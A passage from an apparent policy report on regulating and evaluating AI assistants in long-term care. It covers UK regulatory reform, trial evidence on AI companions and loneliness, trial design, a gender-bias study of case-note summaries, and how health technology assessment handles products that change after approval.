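The same applies to much of the software that staff use. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, some voice tools are not regulated as devices. These tools are intended only to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. If one leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary, the error can therefore fall outside device reporting. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) mentions a new investigation of voice tools in hospitals by HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England. HSSIB considers the tools' safety implications not fully understood.

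The companies at the techUK roundtable thought the Yellow Card scheme poorly suited to AI, and said that reports from clinicians would not be enough. They suggested that products should log their own behaviour and signs of how far clinicians rely on them. Logs would help with the fall sensor and the dizzy man, but they would not reveal the biased pain scores unless someone also checked a sample of residents independently. Monitoring a product can also easily become surveillance of the person using it, since a log of everything a lonely person says to a companion is a serious intrusion.

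### What Britain plans to change

The most thorough official attempt to deal with these gaps comes from Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the foreword, AI, like any technology, "has to prove its worth".

Its most novel proposal is staged authorisation. Health services would use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and it would get fuller authorisation only after performing safely in practice. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. HTN adds that the early stage could involve healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI. This seems a sensible response to the difficulty of testing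 conversation in advance. However, the providers best able to show readiness will probably be large hospitals, and a model that performs safely there, with doctors nearby, may still be unsafe in a 20-bed care home at night.

The Commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting when it declines, while the MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme. The public could look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents. This would help buyers a lot, provided they remember that a popular product with conscientious users can easily have more reported incidents than a worse product that few people use.

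The regulator would get stronger powers, including the ability to fine manufacturers that break the rules. The Commission also found that manufacturers place many AI products in class I by self-declaration, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood. It found that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations and gives initial next steps for each. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing AI devices and the rules that apply to them. That phase will focus on surveillance after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting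 the recommendations does not make them law, so a council buying an assistant this winter has to rely on the existing rules.

The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the present framework is sufficient for safety and performance standards, and that 65% wanted more done on surveillance after sale. These people and organisations chose to take part and could skip any question, so the percentages can't be generalised to the British public, or even to the industry.

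The groups disagreed sharply on innovation. 77% of patients and members of the public called the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. They were much closer on surveillance, where between 61% and 68% of every group thought the present arrangements insufficient. Only 23% of industry respondents thought them sufficient, so companies that complain about regulation in general mostly seem to accept that surveillance is too weak.

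Industry fears the burden of regulation. In MHRA's summary, one industry organisation warns that excessive requirements could hold back AI that would help patients, and another wants rules in proportion to risk to limit compliance costs. Small suppliers have reason to worry. A company that sells a pain app to care homes has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a monitoring team than a maker of hospital scanners, and it will pass on what it spends through a higher price. But if nobody monitors the app, residents usually bear the consequences.

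Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission and chief executive of its research partner, the Health Foundation charity, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to implement and monitor AI at the scale needed. Health professionals had raised similar concerns with the Commission about resources for continuous oversight. If the NHS may struggle, a home care agency with one manager and no data analyst has little chance of doing this alone. Continuous monitoring will help long-term care only if manufacturers do most of the measuring and someone independent can check it.

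### What to ask the manufacturer for

A public buyer doesn't have to wait for these reforms, because a well-run manufacturer should already hold most of the useful documents.

The buyer should ask for the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), if there is one, and the results of every update made under it. The most important pages are those that list the permitted changes and the standard each new version must meet. A supplier may refuse to share details of its training data for commercial reasons, but it has much less excuse for withholding that standard. If no plan exists, the buyer can ask how the company decides whether a change needs regulatory review and request its written reasoning for the last few changes.

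In the EU and Great Britain, manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above must write periodic safety update reports, and those in class I must write a simpler surveillance report. The buyer should ask for the latest report and the number of people using the product, because ten incidents among 200 users is a far higher rate than ten among 200,000. American records of adverse events and recalls are free to search, which is worth doing even for a purchase in Europe if the product is also sold in the United States. When a supplier reports no incidents, the buyer should ask how it looks for unreported ones, and give more weight to an answer that describes sampling and independent checks than to the clean record.

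The version history should give the date of each release, what changed, which underlying model and settings it used, and how it performed in testing. Suppliers of assistants that are not medical devices can provide this too, even though they may have no plan or safety report. Buyers can check a supplier's records quickly by picking a study from the sales brochure and asking which version it tested, which version the regulator or manufacturer assessed, and which version the supplier would deliver. A supplier that can't answer will also struggle to identify which version was running when someone was harmed.

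## Testing whether the assistant helps and whom it harms

To find out whether an assistant helps, someone has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. A complete version history isn't enough, because a user can be just as lonely after a year with a companion that chats exactly as advertised. Researchers have made such comparisons with older adults, but mostly in small trials of products that have little in common with those now on sale.

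### What the pooled trials found

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of several others into one estimate. It pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants in total. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the product, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

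The trials used different questionnaires, so Gou and colleagues converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.3 means the group with the product scored 3 points lower on average, which indicates less loneliness.

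Only three of the trials measured loneliness, with 95 people in each arm. The pooled effect was −0.67, with a 95% interval (the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well) from −2.57 to 1.23. On the same scale, where one standard deviation is 10 points, that range runs from an improvement of about 26 points to a worsening of about 12. Gou and colleagues therefore report no significant effect. The trials couldn't distinguish a large benefit from serious harm, so this result doesn't show that companions do nothing.

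The small number of participants is only part of the reason. If all three trials had measured the same underlying effect, 190 people would have given an interval of roughly 0.28 on either side of the estimate. But the results disagreed far more than chance would explain. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is I², the estimated share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't account for, and here it was 89%. One trial tested a voice assistant, another a robotic seal in weekly group sessions for people with mild dementia, and the third a humanoid robot in care homes, so their average doesn't describe any product that a council could buy.

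The result for depression was clearer. Across seven trials the effect was −0.25, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.02. The trials' results were broadly consistent (I² of only 10.7%) and showed a small benefit. However, most of that benefit seems to come from cognitive training programmes, which had an effect of −0.40. Programmes built around companionship had an effect of −0.07, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.33. One of the training programmes was a computer application tested in 2015. A supplier who cites the overall depression result to sell a talking companion is relying largely on evidence about a different kind of product.

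Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reached a more favourable result for older people without cognitive impairment. They found 17 studies and calculated how much users changed from start to finish. Loneliness improved by 0.350 standard deviations (interval 0.180 to 0.520) in ten studies, and depression by 0.464 (0.327 to 0.602) in nine.

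The two reviews don't really conflict, because Satake and colleagues had too few good studies to compare users with non-users. People can become less lonely during a study for many reasons, including the researchers' attention. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. Satake and colleagues are also cautious about their own figures. Depression scores improved by an average of 1.3 points on a 15-item scale, less than the roughly 1.95 points they cite as the smallest change the scale can reliably detect.

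Buyers will also find more enthusiastic reviews, such as *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of social robots that reports a large reduction in loneliness and calls the evidence robust. Because there are so few trials and the robots differ so much, the estimated effect depends heavily on which studies a review includes.

### Few trials of current models

Gou and colleagues do not describe any of their eight interventions as using a large language model. Satake and colleagues found one study that did, but could not pool its results because the study lacked the necessary figures. According to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?*, that study was not randomised, and only four people completed the ChatGPT programme.

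More recent searches have found more studies, but little of the new evidence is stronger. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* covers 40 studies. Eight were randomised, and none of their results had a low overall risk of bias. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026) add in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* that the review of 40 studies identified no adequately powered trial comparing a language model with usual care. The review did report that upgrading one system to GPT-3.5 made long-term care residents' average sessions about 18 times longer, but residents may talk for longer because the conversation is good or because nobody else is around.

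Studies of newer robots have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression fell more in the robot group. The review also covers interviews with people in London and Osaka about a robot that used a language model. They liked the idea of company but complained of slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation.

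*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a trial of 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Half received a small talking robot for four weeks, and the others could have one afterwards. Human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies, and relatives could send messages through it. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group, a difference of 3.1 points (interval 0.4 to 5.9). The trial suggests that contact with people through a robot can help, but it provides little evidence about what happens when software writes the replies.

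### What to compare the assistant with

A trial against usual care shows whether the assistant is better than leaving things as they are. That is the right comparison if the money would otherwise go unspent, which is rare in long-term care. A council that can afford either 300 AI companions or a telephone befriending service needs to know which helps more.

There is some reason to expect the human service to do well. Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, reviewed 79 studies and found that in-person approaches, particularly group and community activities, tended to work better than technology. Combinations of the two also looked promising. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a Canadian-led experiment in which nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting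 with a supportive AI companion or writing a daily sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. This result may not apply to housebound 85-year-olds, who may have no equivalent stranger to text, but the journal group shows that a comparator can be very cheap.

*Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* reports a Hong Kong trial that offers a practical model for evaluating assistants for older people. Retired volunteers telephoned lonely older people who lived alone, had little money and did not use digital technology. Some callers taught mindfulness or helped people plan rewarding activities, while others only befriended them. An evaluator could add an AI caller to this design, on the same schedule as the volunteers.

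Giving the control group something simpler to use helps to show whether the AI itself adds anything. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games, so both groups had something new to do every day. In a trial of a companion that mostly gives reminders, the control group might get a talking clock.

The table suggests demanding but realistic comparisons for the main kinds of assistant.

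| Assistant | Comparator | Main outcomes | Harms to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion or check-in caller | Regular calls from volunteers | Loneliness; care-related quality of life | Wrong advice, dependence, fewer human contacts |
| Fall or night monitor | Existing sensors and routine checks | Injuries; time until help arrives | Missed falls, false alarms, lost privacy |
| Pain-scoring app | A paper pain scale with the same training | Agreement with independent experts; pain relief | Untreated pain, needless drugs |
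| Note-taking tool | A good template or ordinary dictation | Staff time, including corrections | Omitted needs, unequal summaries |

### Choosing outcomes that matter

A loneliness scale, the obvious measure for a companion assistant, captures only part of what the assistant does. Zhou, Wu and colleagues argue in *From digital companionship to capability building* (2026) that researchers should also ask whether an assistant helps people to learn, make decisions and take part in life. An assistant could comfort someone while gradually making them less independent. ASCOT, the social care questionnaire, covers some of this because it measures more than social contact. An evaluator can use it alongside a loneliness scale, naming one in advance as the main outcome so that nobody can choose the more favourable result later.

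If relatives provide much of the care, the trial should measure their strain too. A monitor may be worth having if it lets a daughter sleep, even if her father notices no difference, but it may make her life worse if it sends her four false alarms a night.

The number of recorded falls can be misleading. A new sensor may detect falls that staff would have missed, so the count can rise even if residents fall less often. Injuries and the time residents spend on the floor are better measures, as long as staff record them the same way in both groups. Staff time is also easy to mismeasure. Software may draft an assessment in two minutes, but the measured time should include the social worker's corrections and approval.

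Evaluators cannot fully remove the risk of bias from self-reported outcomes. Bergsträsser and colleagues judged all 24 randomised trials in their review to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants rated their own loneliness and knew which group they were in. Grateful users may give more favourable answers. In the Japanese trial, staff from one of the companies that provided the service handed out the questionnaires when they installed and collected the robot. Murayama and Takase thought that having participants fill in the questionnaires themselves would reduce bias, but using independent staff as well would have been better.

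Loneliness is a feeling, so researchers have to ask people about it. They can use interviewers who don't know which study group each person is in, and also count visits, outings and calls. Satisfaction surveys by suppliers and agencies can't replace these measures, because they usually lack a comparison group.

### How many people a trial needs

The required size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose a council would consider a companion worthwhile if it reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations, or 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

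n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The pooled loneliness trials had 95 people per arm. At that size, the chance is only about 54%, even if the trials agree perfectly, so evaluators would miss a worthwhile product almost half the time.

The formula also shows how optimism about the effect leads to small trials. Murayama and Takase planned for a difference of 7 points with a standard deviation of 10, because an earlier trial of a robotic seal had reported a difference that large. Detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations requires only 32 people per arm, or 36 after allowing for 10% to drop out. They found a difference less than half as large. It was still statistically significant, partly because they compared each person's score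 with that person's starting score, but the result was too imprecise to show whether the benefit was trivial or substantial.

Adjusting for participants' starting scores can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment cuts the number from 175 to about 132. Dropouts raise the number. A trial that expects to lose a fifth of its participants has to recruit 219 people to finish with 175.

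Trials in care homes need more participants because residents of the same home share staff and routines, so their results tend to be similar. With ten participants per home and a correlation of 0.05 between the results of residents in the same home, the number needed rises by 45%, to 254 people across 26 homes in each arm. Few homes or councils could run a trial this large alone, but a group of them could. New York's first ElliQ programme was large enough for a randomised trial with 400 people in each arm.

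### Designs that fit a real purchase

A waiting-list trial suits an agency that can't deliver every device at once. Suppose a council has 400 suitable people and can install 200 companions now and 200 in six months. Drawing lots is a fair way to decide who goes first, and it provides a comparison group at little extra cost. But people on the list know they are waiting. Some may be disappointed, or may delay joining a lunch club because a robot is coming, which would make the companion look better than it is. The comparison also ends when the second group gets its devices, so the trial can't show whether a benefit lasts for years.

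In a stepped-wedge trial, whole sites switch to the product in random order. For example, 24 care homes might start without a night monitor, and six more could adopt it every three months. This design works well when staff need training and when two residents on the same corridor can't sensibly have different systems. However, later periods contain more homes with the monitor, so a bad winter for flu could look like an effect of the product unless the analysis accounts for the date. If the supplier replaces the model after the last six homes have switched, there are also no homes left without the monitor to compare with the new version.

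Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run, but they are also the easiest to misread because people often join a loneliness programme at a particularly bad time and would have improved somewhat anyway (regression to the mean). In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) looked at everyone who eventually used their robot. Loneliness fell more among people who started out lonelier, but they warn that regression to the mean may explain part of this and that they can't attribute the association to the robot. Before-and-after data can reveal practical problems, such as users unplugging their devices, but they are weak grounds for buying 500 more devices.

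Whatever the design, the trial team should record the supplier's version history, the language, the hardware and the dates on which each participant used each release. If the companion remembers its users, the team should also record how much history each one had built up. The supplier can agree either to keep the version unchanged during the trial or to report every change before it happens. The team should decide in advance how to analyse results from before and after an update. It should also keep a sample of conversations, with consent, so that others can later compare versions.

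### Looking for harm

A trial large enough to detect a benefit may be far too small to detect a rare harm. If none of 175 users has a missed emergency, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%, or 170 people in 10,000. The evaluator therefore also needs staged tests, in which an actor can lie on the floor and call out weakly with the television on, or mention chest pain in the middle of a story about her sister. The tests should also count false alarms, because staff who receive too many will start to ignore them.

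An assistant can give wrong advice because it transcribes a word incorrectly. Omidi and colleagues describe a test of OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition on voice commands from 83 older adults. Whisper made about 21 errors per 100 words for speakers with dementia and about 8 for speakers without cognitive impairment. If the software drops the "not" from "I have not taken my tablets", even a perfect language model will respond to the wrong statement. Language models also make up facts, and their tendency to agree with users could reinforce delusions. Nurses or pharmacists should check a random sample of real conversations.

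Evidence that AI assistants make people dependent or replace human contact is suggestive but hard to interpret. In a four-week study of 981 adults that Omidi and colleagues cite, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, but lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively, or more for companionship, spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The associations were small, and the researchers measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being together at the second survey, so they can't show which came first.

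*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for company were less lonely than the others, particularly if they had few friends and relatives to turn to. Among these users, however, those who were more dependent on AI were lonelier. A single survey can't establish whether AI use caused these differences. A wider review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups, but finds no reliable estimate of how much of either AI causes across a population.

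An evaluator can record how much time people in each arm of a trial spend with others, and ask users whether they become upset when the assistant is unavailable or find it hard to stop talking to it. The trial should also track how family and care services respond. A son may visit less often because his mother now has company, and a council may shorten home visits for the same reason. A trial that keeps visits fixed in both groups will miss these changes.

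Most trials are also too small to detect unequal performance. If 10% of the users in a 175-person arm belong to a minority group, the trial has about 17 such people, too few to show that the assistant works worse for them. Yet such differences are plausible. Omidi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which commercial speech recognition made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three specialists rate GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to expose bias, and concluded that the model could reinforce existing inequities. Direct tests of this kind are practical because the number of test cases can be much larger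 than the number of people researchers could recruit.

### The same person, described as a man and as a woman

The most relevant test for long-term care comes from the London School of Economics. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had a model summarise two versions of a social worker's notes that differed only in the person's gender, then compared the summaries.

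Rickman selected social workers' descriptions of care needs from the records of 3,046 older people receiving care from one London council. He removed notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Meta's Llama 3 then corrected spelling and produced the opposite-gender versions, and another program checked that each pair matched in length, sentence by sentence. That left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

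Four models each summarised every note under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were new in 2024, while Meta's BART and Google's T5 dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Rickman compared the summaries' emotional tone, how often they mentioned subjects such as physical and mental health, and how often they used individual words. He also tested the tools for measuring tone and dropped one because it scored otherwise identical notes about men and women differently.

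Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but BART and T5 showed some. In one pair, BART described a man and a woman as equally insistent on managing alone, but described only the woman as making unwise decisions about her care.

Gemma showed the largest differences. Its summaries contained about 5% more physical health terms and about 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It was also more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document instead of the person, so "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men.

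Individual pairs show why this could matter. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. Given the same notes about a woman, it wrote that "despite her limitations, she is independent". In another pair, the man was described as going to hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman as having "health complications".

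The main problem was omission. Rickman checked 54 medical terms across all the summaries and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would pass most of the worrying summaries, because each sentence is accurate and nothing shows that an illness was left out.

The study is limited to one council, one type of record and notes of no more than 500 words, and it tested small models from 2024 that suppliers have had time to replace. Random variation explains some differences between individual pairs, although about 400 artificial case notes gave similar overall results. The lack of measured gender bias in Llama 3 may not carry over to other tasks, since Rickman cites a study of summaries of Wikipedia content that found more gender bias in the model. He did not test for bias by ethnicity, and automatic word counts can miss subtler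 differences in framing.

Rickman also didn't measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care. They plausibly would, because councils allocate care according to need and a busy manager may read only the summary. But the social worker has usually met the person, which should correct some of the false impression.

Rickman recommends that regulators require bias measurement for language models in long-term care, and has published the code. A council doesn't have to wait for regulators to act. It can ask a supplier to run the test on the model it would deliver, or run the test itself on its own records in a secure system. It could then take the missing step at modest cost by giving social workers one summary from each pair and asking how many hours of care the person needs, telling them the experiment's purpose only afterwards.

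## Assessing a product that changes after the assessment

A council could repeat Rickman's bias test every time its supplier replaced the model, but not a year-long trial of whether an AI companion reduces loneliness. Health technology assessment (HTA) relies mostly on slow studies like that trial, and on the assumption that the product people later use is the one the researchers studied.

Adaptive AI, whose behaviour changes after approval or purchase, often breaks the assumption that a product stays the same after it is assessed. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies can still use their methods to assess one version of an assistant, but they have no dependable way to learn when the product has changed and too few staff to examine every change. Existing frameworks can therefore handle adaptive AI only if someone else, usually the supplier or the buyer, tracks the versions and knows when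 to request a new assessment.

### How good evidence goes out of date

*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to adapt HTA to such products. NICE commissioned the work but doesn't have to follow it. The researchers read 37 documents, nearly half of them guidance or policy papers, so their proposals rest more on judgement than on experience of assessing these products.

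Hill and colleagues call AI "frontier" if its effects, costs and risks depend on how people configure, connect and oversee it, and if it can change meaningfully once in use, whereas the term usually refers to the most capable models. Their counterexample is a locally installed tool that flags a suspected collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, answers only yes or no, and rarely changes. By their definition, a companion built on a cheap two-year-old language model is frontier AI, but a pain-scoring app with a locked model probably isn't. Buyers can use this definition to reserve the extra effort for products that need it.

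The researchers call the basic problem intervention instability. The supplier, or sometimes the organisation using the product, can alter the results by changing the product's model or configuration without changing its name or version number.

When an AI companion keeps changing, even a sound study of it gradually stops being a guide to the product on sale. This evidence decay also affects drugs, because patients and rival treatments change, but with an AI companion the product changes as well.

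It is also hard to say when a product has changed so much that the old assessment no longer applies. A strict threshold gives suppliers a reason to make changes quietly or call them trivial, while a loose one can let a harmful change go unexamined. Fixed review dates are not much help. Hill and colleagues note that NICE used to put such dates in its guidance but carried out relatively few of the reviews. New evidence often sat in registries that nobody was analysing, so NICE could not tell whether a review was worthwhile without first doing much of it.

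### Twelve recommendations in an awkward order

Hill and colleagues make twelve recommendations and sort them by how easily NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| High | Justify the comparator at the planning stage; reflect updates and lifetime use in the economic evidence; assess the AI and its human users together; disclose the assessed use, limits and uncertainties |
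| Moderate | Tie guidance to a version, configuration and use, with review triggers; check that evidence applies in the UK and plan to collect more there; use conditional recommendations and keep them up to date; add a short AI checklist |
| Lower | Specify exactly what system is under assessment; require a plan for managing changes; count the real work of putting AI into practice; build a multidisciplinary assessment team |

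Assessing the AI and its users together means, for example, assessing an AI that makes check-in calls along with the coordinator who follows up its alerts, because the AI is only as good as that follow-up. A review trigger is an event, agreed in advance, that reopens the assessment. The plan for managing changes could be the predetermined change control plan that some device regulators already accept, or something similar. NICE would use the plan to see which changes were coming and decide which should prompt a review, but it would not approve the plan.

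The exact specification and the change plan are both in the bottom group, although much of the rest depends on them. NICE can't tie guidance to a configuration that nobody has described, or keep a conditional recommendation up to date without hearing about product updates. Hill and colleagues call the specification "foundational to many of the other recommendations", but rate it as difficult because there is no agreed format and suppliers' public descriptions are often incomplete or inconsistent. Change plans would also require NICE to follow products between formal reviews, which may need new processes and data flows.

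NICE could therefore adopt all eight of the easier recommendations and still be unsure which system its guidance covered. A council is in a better position because it is dealing with one supplier and one product, and it can ask for a specification before it pays, without waiting for a national template.

### What each framework does when the product changes

NICE's evidence standards framework lists what developers of digital products should be able to show, including performance over time. It sets expectations for developers, so an update does not by itself reopen a NICE decision.

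The recommendations come from NICE's HealthTech programme, whose manual describes three routes (NICE, 2025). Early use is for promising products with little evidence. A committee can recommend these for a fixed period, normally three years, while the company collects more evidence. Routine use is for products with enough evidence for wide adoption. Existing use is for comparing similar products that the NHS already buys.

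Early use deals with change most directly. The company reports on its progress after six months, after a year and then annually, and NICE can alter or withdraw its recommendation at any time. The company should also tell NICE if the product changes significantly in a way that affects evidence collection. This duty is narrow, because a new model might make a companion's conversation duller without disrupting the study, and the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

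Once a product has a routine recommendation, NICE relies on its general surveillance of published guidance, which includes safety and regulatory status. If a new version comes up for assessment, the committee may consider evidence from earlier versions, and the assessors have to comment on how far that is appropriate. This rule is sensible for a hoist with a redesigned handle, but for an AI companion with a new language model it leaves the hardest question, how far the earlier evidence still applies, to the committee's judgement.

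Digital Health's *NICE announces National HealthTech Access Programme* reports that a few high-impact products will also get guaranteed NHS funding and be offered throughout the service, as medicines are. The programme extends NICE's existing technology appraisals, so it deals with change in the same way. A bad update to one of these products could affect the whole NHS instead of a few early sites.

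Germany has gone furthest in legislating for products that change after assessment. Its DiGA directory lists health apps that doctors can prescribe and public insurers pay for. According to BIOPRO, a German life-science agency, an app must be a CE-marked medical device, and its maker must demonstrate a benefit to care or submit a plan for doing so. The same rules apply to changes to apps already listed.

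The German health ministry's amendment *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026) defines a significant change partly by its effects. A change counts if it substantially influences safety, functioning, quality, data protection or the evidence of benefit, or if it alters the group of patients for whom the manufacturer has shown that benefit. Small editorial corrections to a directory entry need only a simple notice. Manufacturers must bundle these notices and may send them four times a year. The draft had allowed two times a year, and the trade association BVMed had asked for four.

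Germany will also require makers of permanently listed apps to track how long and how often people use them and how many give up. The first reports are due by April 2027. For an app meant to be used for 90 days or more, three weeks without use counts as giving up. Reports on users' health and satisfaction follow in 2028. These figures could show that people began giving up on an app after an update. They are weaker evidence of benefit, because the manufacturer collects them, the health and satisfaction surveys are voluntary, and there is no comparison group.

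The international society HTAi suggests agreeing at the start on what would trigger a reassessment. Pichler, Boysen and colleagues (2024) wrote *An operationalization framework for lifecycle health technology assessment* for a task force whose members came from HTA bodies, drug companies and universities. They propose "minimal trigger thresholds" above and below the expected result for each important outcome. If a companion reduces loneliness by 3 points on average, for example, the thresholds might be 1 and 5. A reduction below 1 would alert the HTA body that the product may no longer be worth buying, and one above 5 that more people might benefit from it. The body would then ask whether a new verdict would make any practical difference and, if so, reassess only what had changed. Pichler and colleagues concede that HTA bodies usually can't compel anyone to collect the data.

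ASSESS-DHT, an EU research project, bases its assessment method on a product's stage of development. *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment* (Kanakapura Sriranga, Vasey and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: preclinical work, a trial run in which the software operates without influencing care, early clinical use, comparison with other care, and surveillance. The evidence required at each stage depends on the product's purpose, its risk class, and features such as whether it acts on its own. Surveillance is meant to catch later modifications, but the paper doesn't say how large a change would send a product back to an earlier stage. The method is still in pilot studies.

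*Value assessment of artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes MAS-AI, a Danish-led assessment model based on a literature review, interviews with AI researchers, and workshops with decision-makers and patient organisations. Assessors first examine the health problem, the technology, ethics and law. If these are satisfactory, they assess safety, clinical effects, costs, organisation and patients' experience. A hospital can use the model as a checklist for a thorough assessment, but it would have to decide for itself which parts to repeat after an update.

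| Framework | Who has to notice a change | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| NICE evidence standards | The developer | New evidence, on the developer's initiative |
| NICE early use | The company, if the change affects evidence collection | NICE alters or withdraws its recommendation |
| NICE routine use; National HealthTech Access Programme | Mainly NICE, through general surveillance | A review of the guidance |
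| DiGA directory | The manufacturer; usage figures may help from 2027 | A fresh check of the listing |
| HTAi thresholds | Whoever monitors the agreed outcomes | An alert, then a partial reassessment |
| ASSESS-DHT | Whoever runs the surveillance stage | A re-evaluation |
| MAS-AI | The hospital or other buyer | A repeat of the relevant parts |

NICE early use and DiGA, the two schemes that formally require someone to report changes, both give that duty to the company. They therefore rely on the company to report changes that could reduce its sales.

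### What happens to conditional recommendations

*NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE, counts 236 digital technologies in 33 evaluations since 2010, 27 of them published and six unfinished. About 85% of the evaluations went through the early-use route. Of the 27 published evaluations, 23 recommended at least some of the products, either conditionally or for routine use. In 15 of the 27, NICE listed basic data on effectiveness among the essential evidence that was missing, because studies had no comparison with standard care or were too short.

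Those figures make NICE look more generous than it is, since one evaluation may cover a dozen rival products. In *Learning While Using*, Wong and McArthur, who work for a consultancy that advises manufacturers, looked at the twelve early assessments that NICE published or updated between June 2025 and June 2026. Eleven recommended at least one product, but only 41 of the 89 products assessed got a conditional recommendation.

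It is too early to know how most of these products will turn out. NICE launched the early route in 2022 and evidence collection usually takes three years, so the first full periods could not have ended before 2025. For many of the 41 products, the period runs until 2028 or 2029. The counts above cover recommendations, not how many products later moved into routine use or were dropped.

*NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025), by members of a University of Exeter group that writes assessment reports for NICE, raises doubts about the system. By May 2025, NICE had published 21 early assessments and recommended further evidence collection in 19. Companies had to arrange and fund that research themselves, although a single round of public funding had supported seven projects. A conditional recommendation did not oblige the NHS to pay for the product.

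Lovell and colleagues also found no agreed quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for collecting them badly, apart from a greater risk of rejection at the end. They worry that companies selling digital products will fail to supply the data they agreed to collect, as drug companies often did. If NICE rejects a product after three years, the service is unlikely to recover what it spent on training and new computer links.

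Frequent updates make assessment harder. A product updated monthly will have had about 36 versions by the end of a three-year study. If all 236 products NICE has considered were updated monthly, there would be 2,832 updates a year, while NICE's programme recently published about twelve early assessments in a year. NICE couldn't review every update, and most wouldn't be worth reviewing, so someone has to decide which ones are.

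### A specification for one companion

The sorting has to start from a description of what the assessors judged. Hill and colleagues list what it should cover, and the table applies their list to a hypothetical AI companion that a council offers to older people.

| Part | What the specification says |
|---|---|
| Users and setting | People over 70 who live alone and can consent; nobody with moderate or severe dementia |
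| Purpose | Conversation, suggested activities, and reminders that a nurse or relative has entered |
| Out of scope | Advice on symptoms or doses; decisions about how much care someone needs |
| Model | The exact name and dated version, and the company that supplies it |
| Instructions | The full text and its version number, including tone and forbidden subjects |
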